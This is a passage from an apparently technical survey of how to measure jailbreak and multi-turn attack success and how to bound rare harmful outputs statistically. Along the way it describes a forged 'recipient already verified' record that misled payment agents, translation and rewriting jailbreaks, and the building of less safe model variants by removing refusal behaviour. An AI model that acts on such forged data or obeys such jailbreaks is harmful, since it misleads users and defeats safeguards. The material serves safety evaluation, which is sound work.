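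| Attacks under the three policies that restricted recipients | Final message only | All messages |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using forged system data | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| All other attacks | 9 of 37,140 | 18 of 35,335 |
| Total | 10 of 39,324 | 130 of 37,518 |

The full conversations produced failures about 14 times as often as the final messages alone. Excluding forged-data attacks, the ratio is about two, based on only 27 failures. Nearly all the forged-data failures came from one trick, a fake record showing that a check on the recipient had already succeeded. The trick appeared in 103 attempts from just eight contest sessions. It worked on seven of the 14 models, but not on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

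The breakdown by attack type points to a specific fault that a developer could fix, for example by having the payment system check the recipient itself. An average across attack types would have suggested instead that longer conversations generally weaken these agents. However, sending only the final message removes both the earlier turns and any information in them, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Putting all the messages in a single prompt would show whether the separate turns mattered.

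Of 2,809 attacks under the restrictive policies, 73 defeated at least one model when replayed in full, and none defeated more than five. These replays probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because the messages were written for another model and did not adapt to the new target's replies.

### Why success rates from different papers rarely match

Studies define a successful attack differently. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) describes a standard rule that counts a whole conversation as one attempt and has the judge grade only the last reply. In the safety-training study *TRACE*, an attack succeeds if any reply is harmful. Suppose a tester runs 100 five-turn conversations. Twenty contain a harmful reply only at turn 3, ten contain one only at turn 5, and the rest contain none. The attack success rate (ASR) is 10% if only last replies count and 30% if any reply counts.

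Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that ASRs can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They apply the first condition to the study by Huang and colleagues that linked decoding settings to jailbreaks. That study reported an ASR of 89% for varying the settings and 31% for GCG, an attack that adds optimised text to the prompt. But the 89% came from choosing the best of 392 replies per request, while the GCG figure used only one.

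When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. Higher temperatures mainly gave more requests a small chance of success, which repeated sampling then exposed. They also sent Llama 2 7B 160 plain requests, sampled 50 replies to each at temperature 2.0, and reached an attack success rate of 83%. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a new attack that uses many attempts should at least beat simple repetition.

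Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. Under the original settings, an attack that rewrites the request led a fictional-scenario attack by 32 percentage points. When the team limited both to five candidate replies, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. The team used only 50 requests and small, mostly old models.

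A judge can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate on both models. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. For one model, the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30, so the measured rate is 60%. For the other, the judge's true positive rate is 0.76 and its false positive rate is 0.16, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge's errors create a 14-point gap between two equally safe models.

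Different attacks can also lead judges to make different mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its attack success rate was 96.0% when they judged replies by searching for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a model graded the content. Of the 50 Vicuna replies they inspected, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

Some test requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that the 17-jailbreak study had labelled as forbidden political activity. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in one case, seven cases were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A high attack success rate on such a list may only mean that the chatbot answers ordinary questions.

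Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue that published ASRs are also too high because many jailbreaks fail when repeated. They tested four attacks, including Crescendo, and compared requiring one harmful verdict with requiring ten in a row. The stricter rule lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points but did not change the attacks' ranking. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came from the judge's inconsistency and not from the attacks.

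Requiring ten harmful verdicts also measures something different from ASR@10. An attack that works 90% of the time would succeed ten times in a row only 35% of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries. The requirement is useful for measuring how reliable an attack is, but not how dangerous a persistent attacker is.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

To isolate the effect of conversation, a tester would use the same requests, attacker model, target version and settings in every condition. Each condition would also get the same number of replies from the target, including replies to retries and abandoned branches. With a budget of ten replies per request, the main conditions could be:

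| Condition | Attacker reads earlier replies | Target has earlier turns in view |
|---|---|---|
| the same prompt in ten new conversations | no | no |
| a revised prompt in each of ten new conversations | yes | no |
| one conversation of ten turns | yes | yes |

The difference between the first two rows measures the benefit of revising the prompt, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of keeping the earlier exchanges in the target's context. If the success rates were 40%, 55% and 60%, revising the prompt would account for 15 percentage points and the conversation history for only five. The tester could then condense the successful conversations into single prompts to find out whether the attacks need separate turns.

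*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses part of this design. It limits multi-turn attackers to five turns and gives single-turn attackers roughly as many calls to the target. PAIR, one of the single-turn attackers, can revise its prompt up to five times, but its earlier attempts are not in the target's context.

The rule for success must also be the same in every condition. If any harmful reply counts as a success in the ten-turn conversation, the same must be true in the ten separate ones. People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts from each condition and each target, because an overall accuracy figure can hide differences between them. Results by attack type would show whether one type produced most of the successes.

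Nguyen and colleagues point out that attacks using the same number of replies can still differ in the length of those replies and in the extra computation they need, so a study should report these as well. Equal budgets are mainly useful for explaining why an attack works. To judge the risk from a particular product, testers should allow as many turns, retries and new accounts as a real attacker could use.

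## How many conversations without a failure are enough?

If a tester runs n whole conversations with a chatbot and none ends in harm, the test could still have missed rare failures, just as repeated samples of one prompt could. The number of harm-free conversations needed therefore depends on the failure rate that the safety claim has to rule out.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a conversation fails. If the conversations are independent, all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

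(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use it when a trial records no cases of a side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that there can still be a risk when no events have been observed.

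| Clean conversations | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at a million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 |

The last column shows the highest daily average of failures that the test does not rule out, though the true average may be zero. To rule out an average of more than one failure a day, a tester of any chatbot needs about as many conversations without a failure as its users have in three days. For this chatbot, that is three million conversations.

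The 95% means that a chatbot whose failure rate equals the bound would pass the test 5% of the time, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. A developer who keeps retesting can therefore pass by luck. If a developer tests five successive versions on 300 conversations each, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one version shows no failures is about 22%. A test with no failures is much weaker evidence of safety if the developer does not report the earlier tests.

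Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a test with no harmful responses provides. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another 0.5%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to pass all 520 AdvBench prompts, so a pass is substantial evidence for the lower rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to pass, because even the model with the 0.1% rate would pass 59% of the time.

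Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than showing that one model's rate is below a limit. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough to rule out a 1% harm rate, but that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

### Tests with some failures

For a test with x failures in n conversations, the usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have only a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which x or more would have only a 2.5% chance. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give the two equations. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose which k of the n conversations fail, the upper end solves

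Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.025, summing from k = 0 to x

and the lower end solves the same equation summed from k = x to n. When x is 0, the first sum has a single term, (1 − p)^n, so the calculation is the rule of three with 0.025 in place of 0.05. The upper end is then about 3.7/n. The difference arises because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the top. A report should state which it uses.

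If only the upper bound matters, the tester can put the full 5% into the first equation. The bound is then about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 10.5/n after five. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations with no failures, 4,700 with one or 6,300 with two. The tester has to choose the number of conversations in advance, because someone who keeps adding them until the bound is low enough will pass unsafe chatbots more than 5% of the time.

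A system that only just earned the top MLCommons grade, with 12 violations in 12,000 replies, could have a true violation rate as high as 0.16% if the replies were independent.

Small tests give wide intervals for the failure rate even when they find failures. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, people rated 360 safety cases and found 13 failures, a rate of 3.6% with an interval of 1.9% to 6.1%. The Claude model in the study failed 3 of 90 cases, a similar rate of 3.3%, but with a wider interval of 0.7% to 9.4%.

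An interval also applies only to the settings used in the test. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's replies to one prompt, they saw no harmful replies at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

### What counts as one trial?

The formulas so far assume independent trials. But replies in the same conversation share a history, and samples from the same prompt share its wording, so they tend to pass or fail together. A thousand such replies therefore provide less information about the failure rate than a thousand unrelated ones.

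A common correction divides the number of replies by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of replies in each cluster (a conversation or a prompt) and ρ is the correlation between verdicts in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, the replies are independent. If ρ is 1, every reply in a cluster gets the same verdict and the cluster counts as one trial. For 1,000 clean conversations of 20 replies each, the bounds on the harm rate per reply are:

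| Correlation within a conversation | Effective number of replies | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | about 6,900 | 0.043% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Kaur warns that putting this effective number into the binomial formula gives only an approximation, and recommends modeling the correlation directly. When every verdict is "harmless", the tester cannot estimate ρ from the data and has to assume a value or take one from another test.

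Counting each conversation as one trial, which fails if anything in it is harmful, avoids the problem of correlated replies. But conversations that start from the same scenario can be correlated too. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 simulated conversations, 100 from each of 30 opening scenarios, and none fails. If the scenarios hardly affect the risk, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the scenario alone determines whether a conversation fails, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and up to 9.5% of scenarios could lead to harm. In that case, adding scenarios would help far more than repeating the same ones.

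Published results often leave the unit unclear. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a reference refusal. The interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful. If it flagged a prompt when at least one response was harmful, the total could be anything from 4 to 20, so readers cannot work out the rate per response.

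In adversarial testing, an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has completed only one trial, because the messages depend on one another. Kaur therefore counts whole campaigns as trials, each starting afresh with a different attacker or random seed. If all ten campaigns in a test fail to break the chatbot, the exact formula behind the rule of three still allows a success rate of up to 26%.

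A few campaigns can still be strong evidence if the attack breaks far more unsafe models than safe ones. In Kaur's invented example, an attack breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a campaign is nine times as likely to fail to break a safe model as an unsafe one. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to give equally strong evidence that a harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the attack also breaks 85% of safe models, a campaign is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe model. To know which case applies, the tester has to try the attack on both models known to be safe and models known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report the results.

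### When the judge makes mistakes

At low failure rates, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real failures. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 truly fails, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. In 100,000 conversations there will be about 10 real failures and 1,000 false alarms. The measured failure rate will be 1.01%, about a hundred times the true rate.

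Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It rearranges the formula for a judge's measured rate from the discussion of attack success:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here FPR is the judge's false-alarm rate and TPR is the share of real failures it catches. In the example, (0.0101 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) gives 0.0001, the correct answer.

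The correction works here only because the example supplies the exact false-alarm rate. In practice, people have to estimate it by labeling a calibration set. If they label 1,000 harmless conversations and the judge flagged 10 of them, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.5%, which is fifty times the true rate. Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points would require labeling about 3.8 million harmless conversations. The number of false alarms also varies by chance, typically by about 31 from one test of 100,000 conversations to the next, which is three times the number of real failures.

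*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test. To certify that the true failure rate is below a limit L, the tester checks whether the judge's flag rate is below

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × L

minus a margin for the uncertainty in all the estimates. Consider a judge that catches 90% of failures and has a 1% false-alarm rate, with 100,000 judged conversations and a calibration set of 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful ones. For a limit of 1%, the formula gives 1.89% and the margin lowers it to about 1.4%. A perfectly safe chatbot, with a flag rate of 1%, would normally pass. For a limit of 0.01%, the cut-off falls to about 0.5%, so even a perfectly safe chatbot would normally fail. The method therefore suits fairly common failures, and the study's main illustration uses a limit of 25%.

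The correction divides by TPR − FPR, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that it becomes unstable when a weak judge makes this difference small. If a judge flags harmless and harmful replies equally often, the difference is zero and its verdicts contain no information. *A Coin Flip for Safety* audited judges against 6,442 human-checked samples from attacks and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than such an uninformative judge. Song and colleagues found that two recent judge models gave attack success rates about 30% apart for the same two target models.

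For rare harm, it is usually easier to have people read every flagged conversation. In the example above, that means about 1,010 conversations out of 100,000. Human review removes the false alarms but cannot recover failures that the judge never flagged. If the judge catches a share s of real failures and people confirm none, the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3/(s × n)

With a judge that catches half of all failures, 300 conversations without a confirmed failure rule out only rates above 2%.

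Many judges err towards false alarms. In *SARSteer* (2025), which tested defences for models that take audio input, people checked 500 of a judge's verdicts. The judge had wrongly flagged 43 of 314 harmless replies but missed 3 of 186 harmful ones. However, harm that builds up over several turns may be much easier to miss.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an extreme case. An automated check passed all 100 test conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders, but people then confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Applying the rule of three to the automated result would have given a failure rate of at most 3%. Much of the problem was that the final check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and did not use the judge model's findings. The judge model often noticed defects, and in a set of 220 conversations it recorded a suspected bug in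 125. Most of the defects, such as mistakes about the contents of a basket, were not safety failures, but a safety test with the same fault would also produce clean results. Testers can look for this fault by planting conversations with known failures and checking that the final report includes them.

A test may have both clustered conversations and an imperfect judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, handles both by redrawing its data 10,000 times. Each time, it picks whole papers at random, draws new values for the judge's error rates and uses them to correct the estimate. The spread of the corrected estimates gives the interval. Redrawing from a test with no failures only produces more samples with no failures, so estimating harm that never appears in the sample needs other methods.

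### C3LLM: an interval for whole conversations

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) apply the Clopper–Pearson interval to randomly drawn conversations. The researchers, from the University of Illinois and Amazon, presented the method, C3LLM, at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

They started from 68 harmful goals in the HarmBench collection, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, three language models wrote related but less openly harmful questions, and the team kept 100. These questions form a graph, a network in which a link joins two questions whose meanings are similar but not nearly identical. A conversation is a series of five different questions, which the team drew in three ways:

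- **Random node:** each question comes at random from the whole set. In the main test, each also had a 20% chance of carrying a jailbreak prompt.
- **Graph path:** each question has a link to the next, so the conversation stays on related subjects. In one version the last question can be any of the 100, and in another it must be close to the harmful goal.
- **Adaptive with rejection:** the next question is also a linked one, but the choice depends on the chatbot's reply. After an answer, questions closer to the goal get 2.5 times the weight of the others. After a refusal, the less harmful ones do.

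GPT-4o judged the replies, and a conversation counted as a failure if any reply revealed the harmful information. The team drew 50 conversations for each goal and each of the four distributions, then calculated a 95% interval from each set. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds across the 40 cybercrime goals.

| Model | Random, with jailbreaks | Path to a harmful question | Adaptive |
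|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest lower bound, 72.1%, which corresponds to 42 or 43 failures in 50 conversations. For the chemical and biological goals, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large both reached a lower bound of 55.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's median interval was 0.1% to 10.6% under every distribution. All these models are from 2024 or 2025, so the figures do not describe the leading chatbots of late 2026.

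Each goal allows about nine billion different series of five questions, yet 50 random draws are enough for a valid interval. The interval's width depends on the number of draws and failures, not on how many conversations are possible. This is the main advantage of random sampling over a fixed list of attacks, which supports conclusions only about the attacks on the list.

Fifty conversations can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. Nova Premier had no failures in 50, the best possible result, yet the interval for its failure rate runs from 0 to 7.1%, so it could still fail in about one of every 14 such conversations. The team chose 50 because running more would narrow the interval only a little. That is reasonable when failure rates are near 50%, but not when a tester needs to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

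The "certified" lower bound applies to conversations that GPT-4o flags, because the interval is calculated as if GPT-4o's verdicts were correct. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies, about 23% of harmless five-reply conversations would contain a flag. Each model also has 272 intervals, of which up to 14 or so could miss the true value by chance, and the 95% guarantee for a single interval doesn't extend to a median of 40 intervals.

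Wang and colleagues compared their lower bounds with the share of harmful answers they got when they sent the same questions one at a time. For DeepSeek-R1 and cybercrime, the lower bound was more than five percentage points higher in 157 of 160 combinations of goal and distribution. Part of that gap exists because a five-question conversation gives the model more chances to fail. The bound exceeded the result for fixed five-question conversations by that margin in only 22 combinations.

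The guarantee holds only for the distribution that produced the conversations. For the same harmful goals, Claude Sonnet 4's interval for cybercrime is 2.8% to 20.5% with random questions and jailbreaks but 19.5% to 46.7% with adaptive questions. DeepSeek-R1 shows the opposite pattern. Neither distribution comes from records of real users or real attackers. Kaur gives a short proof that a test of any size can find no failures while most real conversations fail, if all the harm lies in conversations that users often have but the test almost never draws. To bound the product's failure rate, testers must also show how the test conversations relate to the ones people have.

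### Can a bound on each turn cover the whole conversation?

A developer might prefer a guarantee against every attacker of a certain kind, not just an average over random conversations. In August 2026, Liu, Chong and colleagues proposed a way to calculate such a guarantee in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*.

The simplest version starts from a single turn. Let p now be the lowest probability, across all conversation histories and permitted attacker messages, that the chatbot stays safe for one more turn. The chance of staying safe for two turns is at least p × p, and for k turns at least p^k. With p = 0.95, the guaranteed chance of staying safe is only 60% after 10 turns, 36% after 20 and 8% after 50. To guarantee 90% over 50 turns, p would have to be about 0.998.

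This bound can be far too pessimistic because it assumes that every turn is as dangerous as the worst one. But Liu and colleagues prove that it is exact for some systems, such as one where each turn has the same independent risk. Any better guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how conversations behave.

One of their assumptions is that conversations fall into a few "modes", or regions of similar content, and that staying in a mode is safer than moving between modes. In their example, 20 turns include three moves. The chatbot stays safe with probability 0.98 on each ordinary turn and 0.7 on each move, so the bound is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 24%. With p = 0.9, the simple bound would be 12%. The improvement depends on moves being rare, because an attacker who could force one at every turn would reduce the bound to 0.7²⁰, which is less than 0.1%. The team identified the modes from 500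 safe conversations and acknowledges that they may not cover the states an attacker can reach.

The other assumption, "safety persistence", is that with probability at least β, a safe conversation stays safe for the next turn and keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region. This gives a bound of β^k. By the study's own definitions, β is at most p, because staying safe and keeping a distance can't be more likely than just staying safe. The study presents the bound as an improvement when β is greater than p, but it could beat the simple bound only if the estimate of p were too low.

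The formula that combines both assumptions has a similar problem. It simplifies to the bound from modes alone multiplied by β once for each move, so it can never exceed that bound. Yet the published results for Llama 2 over five turns show 36% for the combined bound and 34% for modes alone, which the formula cannot produce from the same estimates.

Even at face value, the guarantees are weak:

| Model | Turns | Certified chance of staying safe | Observed under gradual escalation |
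|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 32% | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 36% | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 2% | 22% |

Liu and colleagues consider their bound confirmed because observed safety always exceeded it. That is a weak check, since a bound of zero would pass it too. They also give the uncertainty of the observed rates as at most 5 percentage points, but with 100 trials it is about 10 points for rates near 50%. The formal guarantee covers only attackers who change up to five characters of a reference message, so it excludes rewording and gradual escalation, the usual methods of multi-turn attacks.

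Multiplying bounds for single turns also takes more data than testing whole conversations. If n samples of single turns are all clean, the rule of three puts p at about 1 − 3/n. To bound the failure rate over 20 turns below 1%, a tester would need about 6,000 clean samples, all from the most dangerous history, and would first have to find that history. About 300 clean conversations support the same 1% bound, but only for the users or attackers who took part in them.

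## How can harm too rare to observe be estimated?

A test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, and measuring a very low rate takes even more samples. If a prompt has probability p of producing a harmful reply and a tester samples N replies, the measured rate typically has a relative error of about 1/√(Np). Measuring a probability of one in 10,000 to within 10% therefore takes about a million replies. Yang, Mittal and colleagues calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that measuring a probability of one in a billion that precisely takes about 100 billion.

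Researchers have tried to estimate rare harms with far fewer samples than direct observation would need. They sample from a less safe model and correct for the difference, extrapolate from models that fail more often, break a rare event into more likely steps, or calculate the probability from the model's internal workings. Nearly all of this work concerns single replies.

### Sampling from a less safe model

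Importance sampling draws replies from a model in which harm is common, then reweights them to recover the rate in the target model. Statisticians call the substitute model the proposal. Let π(a) be the probability that the target gives reply a, and g(a) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let H(a) be 1 if the judge finds the reply harmful and 0 if not. The target's harm probability is

p = Σ π(a) × H(a)

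where the sum runs over all possible replies. Multiplying and dividing each term by g(a) leaves the total unchanged:

p = Σ g(a) × [π(a) / g(a)] × H(a)

This is now an average over replies from the proposal. The tester draws N of them, gives each the weight w(a) = π(a)/g(a), and calculates

estimate = (1/N) × Σ w(aᵢ) × H(aᵢ)

Each term has expected value p, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning repeated tests would average out to the true value. This holds only if the proposal can produce every harmful reply that the target can.

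In this invented example, the target has two possible harmful replies and a total harm probability of one in 10,000:

| Reply | Target | Well-matched proposal | Weight | Poorly matched proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful reply A | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00002 |
| harmful reply B | 0.00009 | 0.45 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
| all harmless replies | 0.9999 | 0.5 | not needed | 0.4999 | not needed |

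If 500 of 1,000 replies from the well-matched proposal are harmful, the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, the correct value. The typical error is about 3%. Direct sampling would need about ten million replies to be as accurate.

The poorly matched proposal also gives a harmful reply half the time, but nearly all of its harmful replies are A, while 90% of the target's are B. In about 90% of tests with 1,000 replies, B never appears, and the estimate is about 0.00001, a tenth of the true value. In most of the other tests, B appears once, and its large weight raises the estimate to about 0.0009, nine times the true value. The estimates average out to the true value over many tests, but almost no single test comes close to it.

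Yang and colleagues divide the variance of the estimate into two parts:

variance = (p²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's replies that are harmful, and χ² measures how much the proposal's mix of harmful replies differs from the target's. It is zero when the mixes are the same. The bracket equals 1 for the well-matched proposal and about 8,100 for the poorly matched one. It would be about 10,000 for direct sampling, so the poorly matched proposal is little better.

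The tester may not notice the problem. When B never appears, all the harmful replies have the same weight, so the estimate looks stable. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can look even when the proposal almost entirely misses a group of failures, because it rarely produces the replies that would reveal the gap.

Matching the proposal to the target is harder for long replies. A reply's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. If the target is 3% more likely than the proposal to choose each token of a 200-token reply, the reply's weight is about 370.

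### How to build the less safe model

Angell and colleagues wanted to avoid the 10,000 replies per request that their repeated-sampling test had needed. They made each proposal from the target model by comparing its activations (the numbers it computes internally) on harmful and harmless requests, then partly removing the pattern associated with refusal.

A model with no safeguards can be too different from the target, so the method includes two adjustments. One mixes some of the target's probabilities into the choice of each token, which limits how large any token's ratio can become. The other uses the less safe model only for the opening tokens, and the target generates the rest of the reply, so the ratio for every token after the switch is exactly 1.

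The ideal proposal would give only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the target does, but nobody can sample from it directly. The team instead drew replies from less safe models with many different settings and weighted the harmful ones to represent the target. They then chose the setting that made those replies most likely. They did this with a tenth of the requests and used the chosen setting for all of them.

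The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked on leading but harmless questions that invited flattery or made-up facts. The reduction in samples was greater for flattery, which was rarer.

The evidence is weaker for the rarest failures. When Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts from 10,000 replies, they left out requests for which the direct count was zero. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated harm probability was 5 × 10⁻¹², too low for any direct test to check. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. A harmless-looking rewording of another request to Phi-4 raised the estimate from about one in a million to 19%.

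Yang and colleagues point out that tuning a proposal in this way requires harmful replies, which may be hard to get when the failure is very rare. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a less safe copy of the model using a signal that rises before the failure appears. If the failure is an AI agent gaining extra permissions and deleting important data, the signal might reward any delete command. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original. The signal must cover every important route to the failure, because the penalty cannot recover a route the signal leaves out.

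The team tested the method mainly on whether a chosen token appears in a short text. This is not a safety failure, but they could calculate its true probability from the model's own token probabilities, even for tokens that never appeared. For 60 events on the small model GPT-2 with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

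Training the proposal took 38,400 texts per event, so the method saves computation only for rare events. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, it needed on average at least 800 times less computation than direct sampling, including training. But for a three-word sequence with a probability of about one in 10,000, it needed more than twice as much computation as direct sampling.

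### Extrapolating from blends of two models

Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from 2026, also uses a less safe variant but does not reweight its replies. It blends the two models' logits for each token:

blended logit = λ × original logit + (1 − λ) × less safe logit

At λ = 1 the blend is the original model, and at λ = 0 it is the less safe one. The blends in between comply with a harmful request often enough for a tester to measure the rate. The developers found that once compliance was below about 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as λ rose. The procedure has three steps:

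1. Start at λ = 0.95 and sample ten replies at a time, lowering λ by 0.05 until at least half of the replies comply.
2. Return towards the original model, sampling up to 100 replies at each step, until a blend gives no compliant replies.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extend it to λ = 1.

Suppose that 10% of replies comply at λ = 0.4 and 1% at λ = 0.6. The rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in λ, so the prediction for the original model (λ = 1) is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. A difference of one reply can change this prediction a lot. If two replies in 100 had complied at λ = 0.6 instead of one, the prediction would be 0.08%, eight times as high. Fitting the line to more blends makes the prediction less sensitive to any one count.

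The developers tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and on a variant with its refusal behaviour removed. They used HarmBench requests that the original model had not complied with in 100 attempts, and checked whether the estimates could separate requests that would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that would not. The method did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it outperformed importance sampling.

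This result shows that the method ranks requests well, but not that its probabilities are correct. If every estimate were 1,000 times too low, the ranking would be the same. The importance sampling in the comparison drew replies from the unrefined variant, without the blending, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues used, so it was not the strongest baseline.

A more basic objection is that the two models may fail in different ways. Suppose the original gives one kind of harmful reply once in a million attempts and another kind once in 100,000. If the less safe variant often gives the first kind but almost never the second, the measured rates reflect only the first. Extrapolating from them gives about one in a million, although the true total is 11 times higher. Importance sampling has the same problem when its proposal is poorly matched, but its estimate at least approaches the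 truth as the number of samples grows. With extrapolation, more samples only measure the same misleading line more precisely.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

A rare event often has recognisable earlier stages. If reaching each stage requires passing the one before, the probability of the event is a product:

P(harm) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(harm | last stage)

If harm is reached through three intermediate stages, and each of the four steps has a one in ten chance, the probability of harm is one in 10,000. A tester who could take 1,000 independent samples at each step would see about 100 successes per step. These 4,000 samples would give an estimate of the probability of harm with a typical error of about 19%. Direct sampling would need about 280,000 samples for the same precision.

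*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to partly written replies. The target model writes many replies at once and pauses after a fixed number of tokens. The software groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to become harmful. It then copies replies in small groups that seem likely to become harmful and drops some from large, ordinary groups, keeping each group's total weight the same. The target model then continues writing.

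Suppose that 98 of 100 unfinished replies have begun a refusal and two have not. The software could continue 50 replies from each group, making copies of the two to reach 50. The replies in the refusal group would share a weight of 0.98, and those in the other group would share 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If five replies in the second group and none in the first end up harmful, the estimated probability of a harmful reply is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. This estimate is unbiased however the software forms the groups, because every token comes from the original model and the copying preserves each group's total weight.

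Unbiased estimates can still require many samples. In one test, a small story-writing model had about a one in 80,000 chance of producing a toxic story. The best grouping used the model's activations early in the text and a toxicity score later, and it needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone needed more than twice as many as direct sampling.

The team also tested Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests with 1,024 samples per run. The table shows the average estimate and the spread over five runs, and the last column shows the spread the binomial formula predicts for one request sampled directly 1,024 times.

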